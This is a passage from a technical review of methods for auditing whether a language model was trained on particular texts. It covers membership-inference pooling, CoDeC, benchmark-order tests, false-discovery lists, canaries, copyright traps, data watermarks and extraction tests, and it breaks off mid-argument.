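In *Scaling Up Membership Inference*, Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024) measured how much pooling helps at different scales. They combined ten scores for each passage, then compared the passages in a document or collection with passages from known non-members. For arXiv papers tested on a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, the AUC was 0.501 for sentences, 0.528 for paragraphs, 0.697 for whole papers and 0.943 for collections of 500 papers.

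Pooling failed where the individual scores were close to chance. For collections of 500 documents, the AUC was only 0.497 for GitHub code and 0.550 for general web pages. Puerto and colleagues conclude that the AUC for paragraphs needs to exceed about 0.51 for pooling to work. When it was 0.51, the AUC for collections ranged from 0.5 to 0.65, and when it was 0.53, the range was 0.6 to 0.9. Length also mattered for single documents, because a document with only three passages gives an auditor few scores to average.

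These results are less precise than they look. The Pile holds out only about 4,800 arXiv papers, so the researchers had to build 1,000 overlapping collections from them, and any chance quirk of those papers affected many collections at once. On Hacker News, the AUC for collections averaged 0.709 over five runs, with a standard deviation of 0.34. The researchers also learned the weights for the ten scores from 1,000 known members and 1,000 known non-members, but an outsider typically has no known members.

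Fine-tuning data was much easier to detect. After a smaller Pythia model made four more passes over a set of Wikipedia articles, detection reached an AUC of 0.997 for collections of 500. For a model fine-tuned on question-answering data, the AUC was 0.793 for a single question and 0.993 for sets of 20.

### Synthetic comparison texts

Few authors have a thousand unseen texts that match their published ones, so Zhao and colleagues tried generating them. Paraphrases from GPT-4 did not work. A classifier separated them from the originals with an AUC of 0.99, partly because GPT-4 overused words such as "remarkable" and "moreover".

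Their better method cuts the suspect collection into snippets of at most 64 tokens and fine-tunes a separate language model on some of them. Given the beginning of each remaining snippet, that model generates a new ending. The real endings serve as suspect texts and the generated ones as unseen texts. The two endings in each pair are closely comparable because they share a beginning, and a classifier could barely tell them apart (AUC 0.522).

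To keep this remaining difference from counting as evidence, Zhao and colleagues train two classifiers to separate real endings from generated ones. One uses only the text, and the other also uses membership scores from the audited model. If the second does significantly better, they attribute the improvement to the audited model's training on the real texts. On the blog posts, the p-value was 0.01 for posts the model had trained on and 0.13 for posts it had not. With a threshold of 0.05, the method gave the right answer for both used and unused texts from all 16 Pile sources tested.

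This reasoning assumes that the text-only classifier finds every difference that the audited model's scores could reveal. Zhao and colleagues' classifier was a small two-layer network. The audited model is much larger, and its probabilities may reflect signs of machine writing that the classifier misses. The results are consistent with this. For unused European Parliament proceedings, adding the model's scores raised the AUC from 0.514 to 0.539, with a p-value of 0.07. Three other unused collections had p-values between 0.06 and 0.09. At the 0.1 threshold that Maini and colleagues used, the test would have wrongly concluded that the model was trained on all four.

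### CoDeC

*Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues, 2025) proposes CoDeC, a method that needs no unseen texts. It tests whether an example from a dataset helps the model predict another example from the same dataset.

The auditor computes the average log-probability of a text's tokens, first alone and then with another text from the dataset placed in front of it. If the dataset is new to the model, the added text usually raises the average, for example from −2.0 to −1.8, by showing the format and vocabulary. If the model was trained on the dataset, the added text helps little and may lower the average, for example from −1.2 to −1.3, by interfering with memorised sequences. The CoDeC score is the percentage of texts whose average falls. Zawalski and colleagues treat scores above 80% as a warning sign. Most unseen datasets scored below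 20%, but some reached 60%.

On 13 models with public training data, CoDeC separated training datasets from unseen ones with an AUC of 0.999, compared with 0.896 for the best of three older scores. However, the unseen datasets were different collections, published after the models' training data, so the experiment does not show that CoDeC can distinguish texts a model was trained on from unseen texts of the same kind.

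Two other results suggest that it mainly detects familiarity with a kind of text. For OLMo 7B, the scores of training datasets had risen close to their final values after about 2% of training, before the model had processed most of its data. And when the researchers fine-tuned a model on questions from MMLU, a popular benchmark of general knowledge, MMLU questions that it had not trained on also received high scores. Zawalski and colleagues say that a high score does not prove a dataset was in the training data. It may still be a useful warning about a benchmark result, since training on close imitations of a test can also inflate the result.

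### The published order of a benchmark

*Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) uses the order of the questions in a benchmark's published file to test for contamination. A model trained on the file may have memorised this order, and would then assign it a higher probability than other orders.

If the benchmark's creators shuffled the questions before publishing them, every order was equally likely. A model that has never trained on the file is then no more likely to give its highest probability to the published order than to any other, even if its training data covered the subject or included individual questions. The auditor joins the questions in their published order, computes the total log-probability, and does the same for, say, 99 random orders. The p-value is the published order's rank among all 100, divided by 100, so ranking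 first gives 0.01.

The test needs no comparison texts, because both sides of the comparison contain the same questions. It also avoids the main difficulty in the impossibility argument, since the creators' shuffle provides the randomness that the p-value needs.

Very small p-values would take an enormous number of shuffles, so Oren and colleagues also divide the file into pieces (50, for example) and shuffle the questions within each. For each piece, they subtract the average log-probability of the shuffled orders from that of the published order. They then use a t-test to check whether the average difference across pieces is above zero. This version can produce tiny p-values with far less computation, but its error rate is only approximately correct, and the proof assumes that the questions are independent.

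To measure how well the statistical test detects contamination, the researchers trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on Wikipedia text mixed with ten test sets of about 500 to 1,500 questions each. The p-values were 0.16, 0.46 and 0.48 for the three sets inserted once, and below 10⁻¹⁰ for all seven sets inserted ten or more times. In another experiment, the statistical test began to detect some sets at two copies, and the researchers put the threshold for detection at around four.

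The published order of a file's questions is not always random. The file may contain numbered items or group similar questions together, and any model may then assign that order a higher probability than a shuffled one. Oren and colleagues checked MMLU's 57 files on two models that could not have trained on them. GPT-2 is older than the benchmark, and BioMedLM was trained only on biomedical papers. The test flagged one or both models on 14 files. A benchmark's creators can prevent this by shuffling the questions and saying publicly that they did.

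The researchers then tested four public models on eight benchmarks and found little evidence of contamination. The lowest p-value was 0.001, for Mistral 7B on a set of science questions, which they call borderline given how many tests they ran. *MEGAVERSE* (2023) applied the same test to multilingual benchmarks and reported contamination for every model it tested except the base version of Gemma. These results also depend on whether the benchmarks' examples were in random order. But if non-random order alone explained the results, the test would probably have flagged base Gemma too.

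The test works only if the model was trained on the questions together and in the published order. If a developer shuffled the questions and trained on them one at a time, as is common in fine-tuning, there is no order to detect.

### An independent audit

Zarzecki and colleagues tested three of these methods on 25 models whose training data they knew or could partly establish, and on several commercial model families for comparison. Of the 335 verdicts on the known cases, 201 were correct, counting inconclusive CoDeC scores as wrong.

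| Method | Correct verdicts | Main failure |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset inference | 105 of 144 | Took differences between a benchmark's training and test questions for evidence of training, and missed much post-training data |
| Synthetic comparison texts | 25 of 47 | Had too little text to generate convincing comparisons |
| CoDeC | 71 of 144 | Gave used and unused texts from the same source similar scores |

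Dataset inference worked best when the comparison texts were a random held-out sample. On four sources from the Pile, it was right in 28 of 32 cases, but it failed to detect training on general web pages for all four model sizes.

Dataset inference did worse when the researchers used a benchmark's test questions as the unseen texts. On OLMo 2, it flagged the training questions of three benchmarks at all three model sizes, but the developer had trained on only one of them, the school maths benchmark GSM8K. The correct verdict on GSM8K therefore carries little weight, because the method also flagged the two benchmarks that the developer had not used. It made a similar error with a family of Polish models, where it flagged the preference-tuning data for all five base models, although they had not yet gone through preference tuning.

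Dataset inference also missed real training. It did not detect the training questions of MedQA, a medical benchmark, in any of the medical models tested. Zarzecki and colleagues still infer that Google's Gemma 3 models probably did not train on GSM8K, partly because the method did not detect GSM8K in them.

The synthetic method failed mainly because benchmarks are small. With only 2,000 documents per source, a text-only classifier separated real endings from generated ones with AUCs between 0.79 and 0.90, so the audited model's scores could add little. On Hacker News, the method wrongly identified the unused texts as training data and missed the texts that were used, at all four model sizes. When the researchers switched to texts from a generator trained on nearly the whole source, the text-only AUCs fell to between 0.51 and 0.57, and the number of correct verdicts rose from 12 to 23 out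 of 32.

CoDeC flagged the training texts from all four Pile sources but also every held-out set, so it was right exactly half the time. Zarzecki and colleagues recommend using it to compare many models on one dataset and look for outliers. None of the three methods could reliably show which part of a benchmark a developer had used.

### Lists with a limited share of errors

A correct verdict on a collection does not show which texts the developer used, and a court may want a list. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure can limit the share of wrong entries on that list. It starts from conformal p-values, which are based on each text's rank among known non-members. With ten suspect texts and a target of 10%, the auditor sorts the p-values and compares the lowest with 0.01, the second lowest with 0.02, and so on up to 0.10. The auditor then finds the last p-value that falls within its limit and flags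 that text and every text before it.

Suppose the lowest p-values are 0.002, 0.012, 0.024 and 0.035, and the rest are above 0.2. The fourth is within its limit of 0.04 and no higher p-value is within its own limit, so the auditor flags four texts. If the assumptions hold, the share of wrong flags averages at most 10% over many such audits, but individual lists can be much worse. If the developer used none of the texts, every flag is wrong, so a 10% target allows a 10% chance of an entirely false list. An auditor preparing an accusation should probably choose a lower target.

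*Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) makes the procedure less strict when many of the suspect texts are members. The p-values of non-members are spread evenly between 0 and 1, while those of members are rarely close to 1, so the number of p-values near 1 can be used to estimate how many texts are non-members. If an estimated half of the texts are non-members, the method halves all the p-values before applying the limits. The proof covers the case where the number of suspect texts approaches infinity, and assumes that the suspect and comparison texts are drawn independently from the same distribution.

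Even with the gain, most members went undetected. In one set of tests on WikiMIA with a 10% target, the share of members found rose from 0.5–1.7% to 1.7–5.9%, depending on the membership score.

Niu, Ge and Huang (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models*, give guarantees that hold for collections of any size and allow the scores to depend on one another. Their method divides each document into chunks and compares each chunk's score with those of chunks from known non-members, which gives a p-value $p_j$. It then averages a transformed value over the document's $J$ chunks:

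$$T=\frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\cot(\pi p_j)$$

The transformation makes a few revealing passages easier to detect in a long document. Suppose seven of eight chunks have a p-value of 0.5 and the other has 0.01. The average p-value is an unremarkable 0.44. The transformed values are 0 for the seven chunks and about 32 for the other, so their average, $T$, is about 4. The auditor gets the document's p-value by ranking its $T$ among those of known non-member documents.

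For collections, a second test compares the distribution of document scores with that of the non-members. On arXiv papers and a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, this test detected a difference in about 75% of collections of 30 papers and 100% of collections of 100 when half of the papers had been used in training. But the list, with a 10% target, included fewer than 10% of the members, and only 11% to 13% even when all the papers were members. After two passes of fine-tuning on medical question-and-answer records, the list included about 75% of members when half the records tested were members.

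The null hypothesis of the collection test is that the two distributions are the same. Any difference between them can lead to a rejection, so a rejection does not by itself mean that the model trained on the texts.

### Whether an outside auditor can meet the conditions

The summary that accompanied *Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models* at a 2026 conference presents the method as a response to the impossibility argument. The method limits the expected share of errors in a set of texts instead of proving membership one text at a time, but it still requires exchangeability. Its guarantees apply when chance decided which non-members ended up among the suspect texts and which among the comparison texts. They do not apply to Zhang, Das and colleagues' example, where the texts were not exchangeable because one text's loss varied between training runs while every other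 text's stayed fixed.

In their experiments, researchers can arrange this by drawing the unused suspect texts and the comparison texts from the same pool. An outsider has to find comparison texts elsewhere. Both papers suggest texts published after the model's training, but these may differ from the suspect texts simply because they are newer. Maini and colleagues showed the danger by replacing the members in WikiMIA with older Wikipedia texts, so that Pythia had trained on neither the older nor the newer set. Min-K% still separated the two sets with an AUC of about 0.7, and no false-discovery procedure corrects for such a shift.

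Smaller mismatches matter too. When Niu and colleagues increased the share of long answers among the comparison texts for the medical records, the share of wrong flags exceeded the 10% target in collections where one record in ten was a member. They also prove that if the joint distribution of all the scores differs from an exchangeable one by at most $\delta$, the error rate rises by at most $\delta$. A test with a 1% FPR and a $\delta$ of 0.05 could therefore have an FPR of up to 6%. An outsider cannot directly measure $\delta$. Because $\delta$ covers all the scores together, small differences between individual texts can add up to a large $\delta$ in a big collection.

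Even when the texts are exchangeable, a small comparison set also leaves the true FPR uncertain. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) gives a formula for how the FPR varies from one comparison set to another. With 99 comparison texts and a nominal FPR of 1%, about one set in seven has a true FPR above 2%. With 999, the true rate is usually between 0.5% and 1.7%.

To learn how to combine the scores, Niu and colleagues' method also needs some documents whose membership the auditor already knows. They suggest getting these membership labels from the developer. A cooperative developer could also supply texts that it set aside at random.

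Without such help, authors could toss a coin for each new text and publish it only if the coin lands heads. This would remove systematic differences in date, subject and quality between the published and private texts. But as with the Harry Potter books, other people could still quote or discuss the published texts, so the method works best for texts that few people repeat.

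## Planting random text before publication

Few authors could withhold half of their work for comparison with the other half, but adding a random string is much easier. Suppose a news site draws a nine-digit number at random and adds it to its articles before publishing them. It could have drawn any of a billion numbers, and a model that never trained on the articles should treat the chosen one like all the others. The unused numbers are ideal comparison texts because they have the same format and length as the planted one, and only chance decided which number the site published.

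### The rank test

Let $\mathcal{X}$ be the set of strings that the owner could have planted and $x$ the one the owner did plant. The rank of $x$ is the number of candidates, counting $x$ itself, that are at least as probable as $x$ under the model. The auditor sets a limit $k$ in advance and makes an accusation if the rank is $k$ or lower. Zhang and colleagues prove that

$$\mathrm{FPR}\le\frac{k}{|\mathcal{X}|}$$

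on two conditions: the owner chose $x$ uniformly at random from $\mathcal{X}$, and the choice did not influence any other text in the training data. The proof is short.

1. Take any model that the developer could have produced without training on the string, and hold it fixed. It puts all the candidates in a single order.
2. At most $k$ candidates can have a rank of $k$ or lower. Ties can only reduce that number.
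3. The model does not depend on the owner's draw, so the chance that the draw landed on one of those candidates is at most $k/|\mathcal{X}|$.
4. This is true of every such model, so it is also true on average over all the models that training could have produced.

The test doesn't require retraining a model or knowing what else the developer trained on. It also works for the erratic model in Zhang and colleagues' earlier example, whose loss on one text depended on the training run. Such a model may give a very high probability to some string it never trained on, but the owner, who drew a string at random, is unlikely to have picked that one.

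Uniform choice rules out numbers that a person makes up. People tend to pick dates and patterns such as 123-456-789, to which a model may assign high probability because they are common on the web. The Harry Potter example failed the other condition. To meet it, Zhang and colleagues suggest hiding a random-looking string in a page's HTML code, where a crawler will collect it but readers will not see or discuss it. Another site may still copy the whole article, including the string. A rank near the top would then be good evidence that the developer trained on the string, but the developer might have got it from the copy.

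### Exposure as a p-value

Carlini and colleagues express the rank in bits:

$$\text{exposure}(x)=\log_2|\mathcal{X}|-\log_2\text{rank}(x)$$

A string in the middle of the list has an exposure of 1 bit, and each further bit halves the share of candidates that rank as high. The maximum is $\log_2|\mathcal{X}|$, or 29.9 bits for a nine-digit number. Rearranging the definition gives

$$\frac{\text{rank}(x)}{|\mathcal{X}|}=2^{-\text{exposure}(x)}$$

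The left side is the p-value of the rank test, so exposure is that p-value on a logarithmic scale. An exposure of 10 bits means a p-value of 1 in 1,024, and a test with a 1% false positive rate requires an exposure of at least 6.64 bits to reject the null hypothesis.

A model may not produce a planted string even when the string's exposure is high. In Carlini and colleagues' experiment with financial news, the planted number ranked first among a billion numbers. It began with 2, but the most probable digit after "The random number is" was 0. An auditor who read only the model's replies could have missed the planted number.

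The number of copies needed to produce a given exposure varies widely. A small translation model trained on 100,000 sentence pairs reached roughly 10 bits after a single insertion. Google's Smart Compose, trained on billions of word sequences, needed 10,000 insertions to reach the same level.

### A news site's identifier

Suppose the news site drew 456-844-200 at random and put it in a hidden line on every article. A developer later releases a model that returns token probabilities. Scoring all billion candidates would take too long, so the site draws 999 other nine-digit numbers at random. It places each of the 1,000 numbers after the same words, adds up the model's loss over the digits, and sorts the totals.

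| Rank of the planted number | p-value | Estimated exposure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 10.0 bits or more |
| 8 | 0.008 | 7.0 bits |
| 40 | 0.040 | 4.6 bits |
| 500 | 0.500 | 1.0 bit |

If the site has set a 1% limit on false accusations, it makes an accusation when the planted number ranks from 1 to 10. Sampling does not weaken the guarantee, because under the null hypothesis the planted number is one of 1,000 random draws.

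Getting a p-value of 1 in 100,000 by counting would require 99,999 alternatives. Carlini and colleagues offer a shortcut: fit a smooth curve to the losses of the sampled alternatives and measure the share of it that lies below the planted string's loss. In their experiment, the curve closely fit a million samples. But when the planted string has a lower loss than every sample, the estimate depends on a part of the curve where there are no data, so a plain count is easier to defend in a dispute.

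The site could instead give each article its own number, which would let it test articles separately. If it tested 200 numbers at a 1% false positive rate, it should expect two false positives from a model that had trained on none of them. Each number would also appear only once, and a large model rarely memorises a number it has seen once.

### Copyright traps

Mapmakers used to add fictitious streets to their maps so they could recognise copies. In *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) tried something similar with books, using Llama 2 7B to generate unusual sequences of text and planting each one in a different public-domain book. A partner team then trained CroissantLLM, a 1.3-billion-parameter model, on 3 trillion tokens that included these books, going through each book twice.

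Two existing methods for identifying whole books in the training data had AUCs of only 0.513 and 0.524 on books without traps. For the traps, the researchers divided the model's loss on each sequence by Llama's loss and compared the planted sequences with others they had generated in the same way but left out. The AUC depended on the trap's length and the number of copies in the book:

| Copies in the book | 25 tokens | 50 tokens | 100 tokens |
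|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.490 | 0.510 | 0.550 |
| 10 | 0.515 | 0.506 | 0.552 |
| 100 | 0.524 | 0.521 | 0.639 |
| 1,000 | 0.557 | 0.627 | 0.748 |

Even the best result is too weak to support an accusation about a single book. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.748 means the test detects only about 8% of traps at a 1% FPR. A publisher with a separate trap in each of its books could pool the scores. Because the publisher can generate as many alternatives as it needs, the arithmetic used for dataset inference applies, and about 15 books would give a 90% chance of detection.

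Less predictable text was easier to detect. Among the 100-token traps repeated 1,000 times, the AUC rose from about 0.65 for the most predictable traps to about 0.8 for the least predictable. Repeating a real 50-token passage from the book 100 times did not help detection (AUC 0.492).

Meeus and colleagues did not use a rank test, so their method does not limit the false positive rate. An owner can limit it by generating a large set of traps, choosing one at random to plant, and keeping the rest unpublished.

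### Data watermarks

A data watermark applies one random choice across a whole collection of documents. Wei, Wang and Jia (2024) tested two kinds in *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks*. One adds the same string of random characters to the end of every document. The other replaces some letters with Unicode characters that look identical, such as a Cyrillic letter in place of a Latin "a". A secret random seed determines which letters are replaced in each word. Readers can't see the change, but it breaks familiar words into unusual tokens. To test a model, the auditor compares its loss on the published version with its loss on versions made from other seeds.

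The researchers trained models with 70 million parameters on 100 million tokens. Marking more documents lowered the model's loss on the planted string, but only marginally beyond 200 documents. Longer strings also helped, because the score is an average over the string's tokens. Averaging over more tokens makes the scores of the unused alternatives vary less, so an unusually low loss stands out more clearly.

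They then planted an 80-character string in 256 documents and increased the rest of the training data to as much as 12 billion tokens. The mark weakened steadily in the 70-million-parameter model but hardly at all in the 410-million-parameter model.

Wei and colleagues also studied BLOOM, a much larger model with 176 billion parameters and publicly searchable training data. Programmers' posts often contain hashes, which are random-looking strings of letters and digits that a program computes from a file. The researchers compared BLOOM's loss on hashes in its training data with its loss on random strings of the same length. Hashes that occurred more than about 90 times were reliably detectable at an FPR of 5%. Some 128-character hashes stood out very clearly after only 12 occurrences, while 32-character ones needed more than 100. A nine-digit identifier offers enough alternatives for a very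 low FPR, but it is even shorter than these hashes, so it gives the model little to memorise.

BLOOM had about 135 times as many parameters as CroissantLLM and trained on about an eighth as many tokens. Both differences probably made its hashes easier to detect than CroissantLLM's traps. Current commercial models are large but also train on far more text, so neither 90 nor 1,000 copies is a reliable guide to how many an owner needs today.

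### Traces of watermarked text

Some companies watermark the text that their language models write. A common method uses a secret key and the last few tokens to split the vocabulary at random into a "green" list and a "red" list, then makes green tokens slightly more probable. Anyone with the key can check whether a text has more green tokens than expected by chance. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) found in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* that a second model trained on such text picks up some of the preference for green tokens.

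To test a suspect model for exposure to the watermark, the auditor runs watermarked text through it and notes the most probable next token at each position. If a quarter of the vocabulary is green at every step, a model with no exposure should produce about 2,500 green tokens among 10,000 predictions, with a standard deviation of 43. A count of 2,700 would have a p-value of about 2 in a million. The random key serves the same purpose here as the news site's random number.

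Sander and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 7B on 14 million tokens of instructions and answers. When 5% of the data came from a watermarked model, an auditor with the fine-tuned model's weights could detect the watermark's trace with a p-value below 10⁻⁵, even without the exact training texts. An auditor who had neither the weights nor those texts, and could only read the model's replies, needed about 10% of the data to be watermarked. Further fine-tuning on human-written text weakened the trace but did not remove it.

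The count is valid only if the auditor scores each combination of tokens once and skips those already present in the prompt. A model often repeats phrases from its prompt, and a watermarked prompt contains many green tokens. Without these precautions, the test that used only the models' replies gave average p-values below 10⁻³⁰ for models that had never trained on watermarked text. With them, the average was 0.42, close to the 0.5 expected.

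A novelist or newspaper could use this method only by publishing text that a language model had rewritten, which many would refuse to do.

### Invisible characters

Li, Eichler and colleagues (2025), in *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique*, mark documents with invisible Unicode characters, which leave the visible text unchanged. Each mark has a cue, which the owner scatters through some parts of a document, and a reply, which the owner puts in the parts that follow. The auditor prompts the model with text containing the cue and checks whether the hidden reply appears in the output, so the test needs no token probabilities. The auditor then repeats the test with marks the owner could have drawn but did not use.

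Li and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B on 1,000 blog posts, poems or news articles, with 40 marked documents in most tests and 60 in one. They detected 29 of 30 planted marks, or 96.7%. None of the 99 unused marks produced its reply in more than 100,000 attempts, so they report a false positive rate of 0%. With 100 candidates, however, the rank test guarantees only that the rate is at most 1%.

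The marks also worked when 50 owners each used a different one, and the reply appeared in more than 80% of attempts. Unicode lookalikes failed in the same experiment. Each word has only a few lookalike spellings, so when many owners use the method, the model learns most of the alternatives too. The test then loses statistical power but doesn't produce more false accusations.

Li and colleagues studied only fine-tuning, and they do not claim the method would work in pre-training, where a few dozen documents are a far smaller share of the data.

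### SIGIL's simulated detection rate

*SIGIL* (Weinberg, 2026) proposes planting canaries, which can be rare words, invented phrases, odd word order, distinctive claims or code identifiers. Weinberg simulated the results and did not train or test any language model. The simulator drew 30 made-up probe scores for each imaginary model and raised their average according to a formula that favoured larger models and more canaries. The formula therefore produced the reported detection rate of 73.4% at a 1% false positive rate, which is for a 7-billion-parameter model when the owner marks 10% of the documents.

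The figure also conflicts with the paper's other results. The average test score in that setting was 2.35, and the threshold for a 1% FPR was 2.326. If the scores are spread evenly around their average, only about half of the marked models should score above the threshold.

SIGIL's test also has a weaker basis than a rank test, because it compares canary queries with "matched" control queries, and its false positive rate depends on how closely the two sets match. One suggested canary is a sentence about a fictitious "Weinberg transform", which other people could repeat or discuss.

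### How the tests compare

| Study | Model | Planted text | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meeus and colleagues | 1.3 billion parameters, pre-training | 100-token trap, 1,000 copies in one book | AUC of 0.748 |
| Wei and colleagues | 410 million parameters, pre-training | 80 random characters in 256 documents | Strong detection with up to 12 billion training tokens |
| Wei and colleagues | 176 billion parameters, pre-training | None; hashes already in the data, over 90 occurrences | Reliable detection at a 5% FPR |
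| Sander and colleagues | 7 billion parameters, fine-tuning | Watermarked text, 5% of the data | p-value below 10⁻⁵ with the weights |
| Li and colleagues | 7 billion parameters, fine-tuning | Invisible marks in 40 or 60 of 1,000 documents | 29 of 30 marks detected |
| Weinberg | None | Simulated canaries | No measured detection rate |

### What makes a canary harder to detect

Developers usually remove duplicate documents, but this does not remove a string that recurs in different articles. Removing duplicate passages takes more computation, but it would delete most copies of a trap. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) proposes "fuzzy" traps, near-copies of one reference sequence that an exact search would not match. Liu and colleagues' experiment with garbled texts suggests that a model can still learn the reference sequence from such copies.

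Planted text can survive standard data filtering. Meeus and colleagues report that common filters for odd or improbable text did not affect their traps. They also put a trap in an invisible HTML element and confirmed that Apache Nutch, the crawler software behind the public web archive Common Crawl, collected it. Li and colleagues' marks survived six standard cleaning pipelines. But a developer who knows about invisible characters can strip them out with a simple program. Removing them lowers the chance of detection without raising the false positive rate, so a negative result is weak evidence that the developer left the articles out.

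The text around a canary can matter more than the number of copies. In fine-tuning, developers typically train a model to predict only the answer, with the question as context. For the OpenAI study *Unmasking the Secret Code*, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B on bank customers' queries, including 64 canaries with made-up names and four-digit codes. The answer always contained the code. In some runs the query also contained it, and in others the researchers blanked it out of the query.

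The researchers then hid the code and ranked it among all 10,000 possibilities. The median exposure reached the maximum of 13.29 bits by 16 appearances when the code had been missing from the queries, but was still below 1.2 bits after 64 when it had been visible. The models in the visible-code runs had learned to copy the code from the query, and if the researchers put a different code there, the models reproduced that one every time.

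A publisher's canary could be lost in this way if a developer turned articles into summarising exercises, because the model would be trained to predict only the summary and not the article. Copying may also partly explain why copyright traps are weak. Inserting a 100-token trap 1,000 times in a book of average length would put about ten copies in every 2,048-token stretch that CroissantLLM processed at once. The model could predict nine of them by copying the one before, which might teach it little. Nobody has tested this explanation for pre-training. It fits Wei and colleagues' observation that two hashes repeated many times in a single document left only weak traces in BLOOM, though they attribute this to the copies falling in fewer training batches.

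Exposure also depended on when in training the planted text appeared. With a constant learning rate, text that appeared eight times had a median exposure of 3.68 bits if it appeared early and 13.29 bits if it appeared late. With a falling learning rate, the median was 8.76 bits for early text and 1.32 bits for late text.

The other canaries in the data also had a large effect. Codes that appeared four times had a median exposure of 3.36 bits when every canary appeared four times, and 13.29 bits when some of the others appeared more often. Mixing rare and frequent canaries in an experiment may therefore make the rare ones look easier to detect than they would be without the frequent ones. The rank test's FPR remains valid despite these effects, because if a model never trained on the planted string, that string is no more likely to rank highly than any of the alternatives.

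### Fixed strings in benchmarks

BIG-bench, a large collaborative benchmark for language models, includes one fixed public string with a long random-looking identifier in its files, so that developers can find the files and exclude them from training data. People often call the string a canary, and some treat a model's ability to recite it as proof that the developer trained on the benchmark.

That inference is weak for the same reason as in the Harry Potter example. Web pages about contamination and code that filters out benchmark data can both contain the string, so a model may have learned it without training on any benchmark questions. BIG-bench also did not set aside random alternatives for a test. An auditor could generate new identifiers in the same format and rank the real one among them, but a high rank would show only that the model had trained on the string somewhere.

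A model that fails to recite the string may still have been trained on the questions. The developer may have deleted the line that contained the string and kept the questions, or collected the questions from a page that never included it.

Developers can filter by the string only if they know about it, but publicizing it spoils it as evidence. A benchmark's creators could publish one string for filtering and plant a second, secret one for testing. They could also watermark the questions. In *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking*, Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2025) had a language model rephrase the questions in three benchmarks, using a secret key to watermark the text. Existing models scored about the same on most of the rephrased versions as on the originals.

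They then trained 1-billion-parameter models on 10 billion tokens and mixed in the rephrased questions. The test gave a p-value of about 0.001 when contamination raised accuracy by 5% on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. Uncontaminated models had p-values near 0.5. The researchers describe the p-value as an upper bound on the probability that a model is uncontaminated, which is not what a p-value measures. Their test needs the model's next-token predictions, so the developer would have to run it on a closed model.

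### Designing a canary

An owner who wants to test future models has to make most of the decisions before publishing.

1. Draw one long string with a random number generator and use it for the whole collection. The results from BLOOM favour 128 characters over 32.
2. Before publication, give a third party a cryptographic fingerprint of the string, along with the set it came from and the planned test. Li and colleagues use such a record to stop an owner from choosing a different string after seeing the model's scores.
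3. Put one copy in each of as many documents as possible, preferably several hundred. Many copies in one document are likely to be worth less.
4. Run the published pages through common crawling and text-extraction software to check that the string survives.
5. When a new model comes out, first try the test on an older model that predates publication. The string should rank no better than chance there. If it ranks near the top, something is wrong with the alternatives or the scoring.
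6. Rank the string in the new model with the same preceding words for every alternative, and apply the limit set in advance.
7. If a news report or court filing prints the string, retire it and plant a new one, because later models may learn the old one from those pages.

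## Extracting training text from a model

An owner has to plant a canary before a developer collects the text, so canaries can't help with a novel published ten years ago. For existing text, an auditor can try extraction instead. A long enough match between the model's output and the original can be strong evidence that the model was trained on the passage, and it doesn't require the comparison texts that membership scores need. The strength of the evidence depends on the length of the match, the prompts that produced it and where else the passage has appeared.

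### Greedy and probabilistic extraction

The standard test splits 100 consecutive tokens into a 50-token prefix and a 50-token suffix. The auditor gives the model the prefix and checks whether it continues with the suffix. In greedy extraction, the software always picks the most probable next token, so a given prefix always produces the same continuation. The test succeeds if that continuation is identical to the suffix.

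A near-tie between two tokens can make a greedy test fail. Chat services usually pick tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, so the suffix may still come up often in practice. Probabilistic extraction measures how often. The auditor multiplies together the probabilities of the 50 suffix tokens:

$$p=\prod_{t=51}^{100}\Pr(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

This requires token probabilities, but the model does not have to generate anything. After $n$ independent attempts with the same prefix, the chance that the exact suffix has appeared at least once is

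$$1-(1-p)^n$$

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, give an example from *The Great Gatsby*. When they prompted Llama 1 13B, an open model from Meta, with one passage, the greedy continuation differed slightly from the book, so the greedy test failed. But the exact suffix had a probability of 14.3%, barely lower than the greedy continuation's 14.8%. To have a 95% chance of seeing it, an auditor needs

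$$n=\frac{\ln(0.05)}{\ln(1-0.143)}\approx 19.4$$

or 20 attempts. If the auditor also accepts continuations that differ from the book by up to five tokens, the probability is at least 71.6%, and three attempts are enough.

The greedy and probabilistic tests agree when $p$ is above 50%. Every token in the suffix must then have a probability above 50%, which makes it the most probable token at its position, so the greedy test succeeds too. When $p$ is lower, the greedy test may succeed or fail.

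### Near-verbatim recall

Auditors need a different measure to find out how much of a book a model can write out. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) uses near-verbatim recall, the share of the book's words that appear in the output in long, nearly exact passages.

To measure recall, the researchers first line up the model's output with the book and find every run of identical words. They join runs separated by one or two words and discard any result shorter than 20 words. Then they join what remains across gaps of up to ten words and discard anything shorter than 100 words. Only the identical words count towards the total. Suppose the output for a 50,000-word novel contains one such passage with 6,000 matching words, another with 1,500, and hundreds of matches too short to keep. The recall is 7,500/50,000, or 15%. Passages that appear in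 the wrong order may not count, so the measure tends to be too low.

### Why a long match can stand without comparison texts

Zhang and colleagues accept extraction as a training data proof because it resembles the rank test for canaries. In a greedy test, the disputed passage has to rank first among all the texts that could plausibly follow the prompt. If the auditor tries a set of prompts $\mathcal{P}$, and $\mathcal{U}$ is the set of plausible outputs, then approximately

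$$\mathrm{FPR}\lesssim\frac{|\mathcal{P}|}{|\mathcal{U}|}$$

Each prompt gives a model that never trained on the passage one chance to produce it by luck, and more plausible outputs make each of those chances smaller. Suppose that two tokens are plausible at each position and the auditor tries 1,000 prompts:

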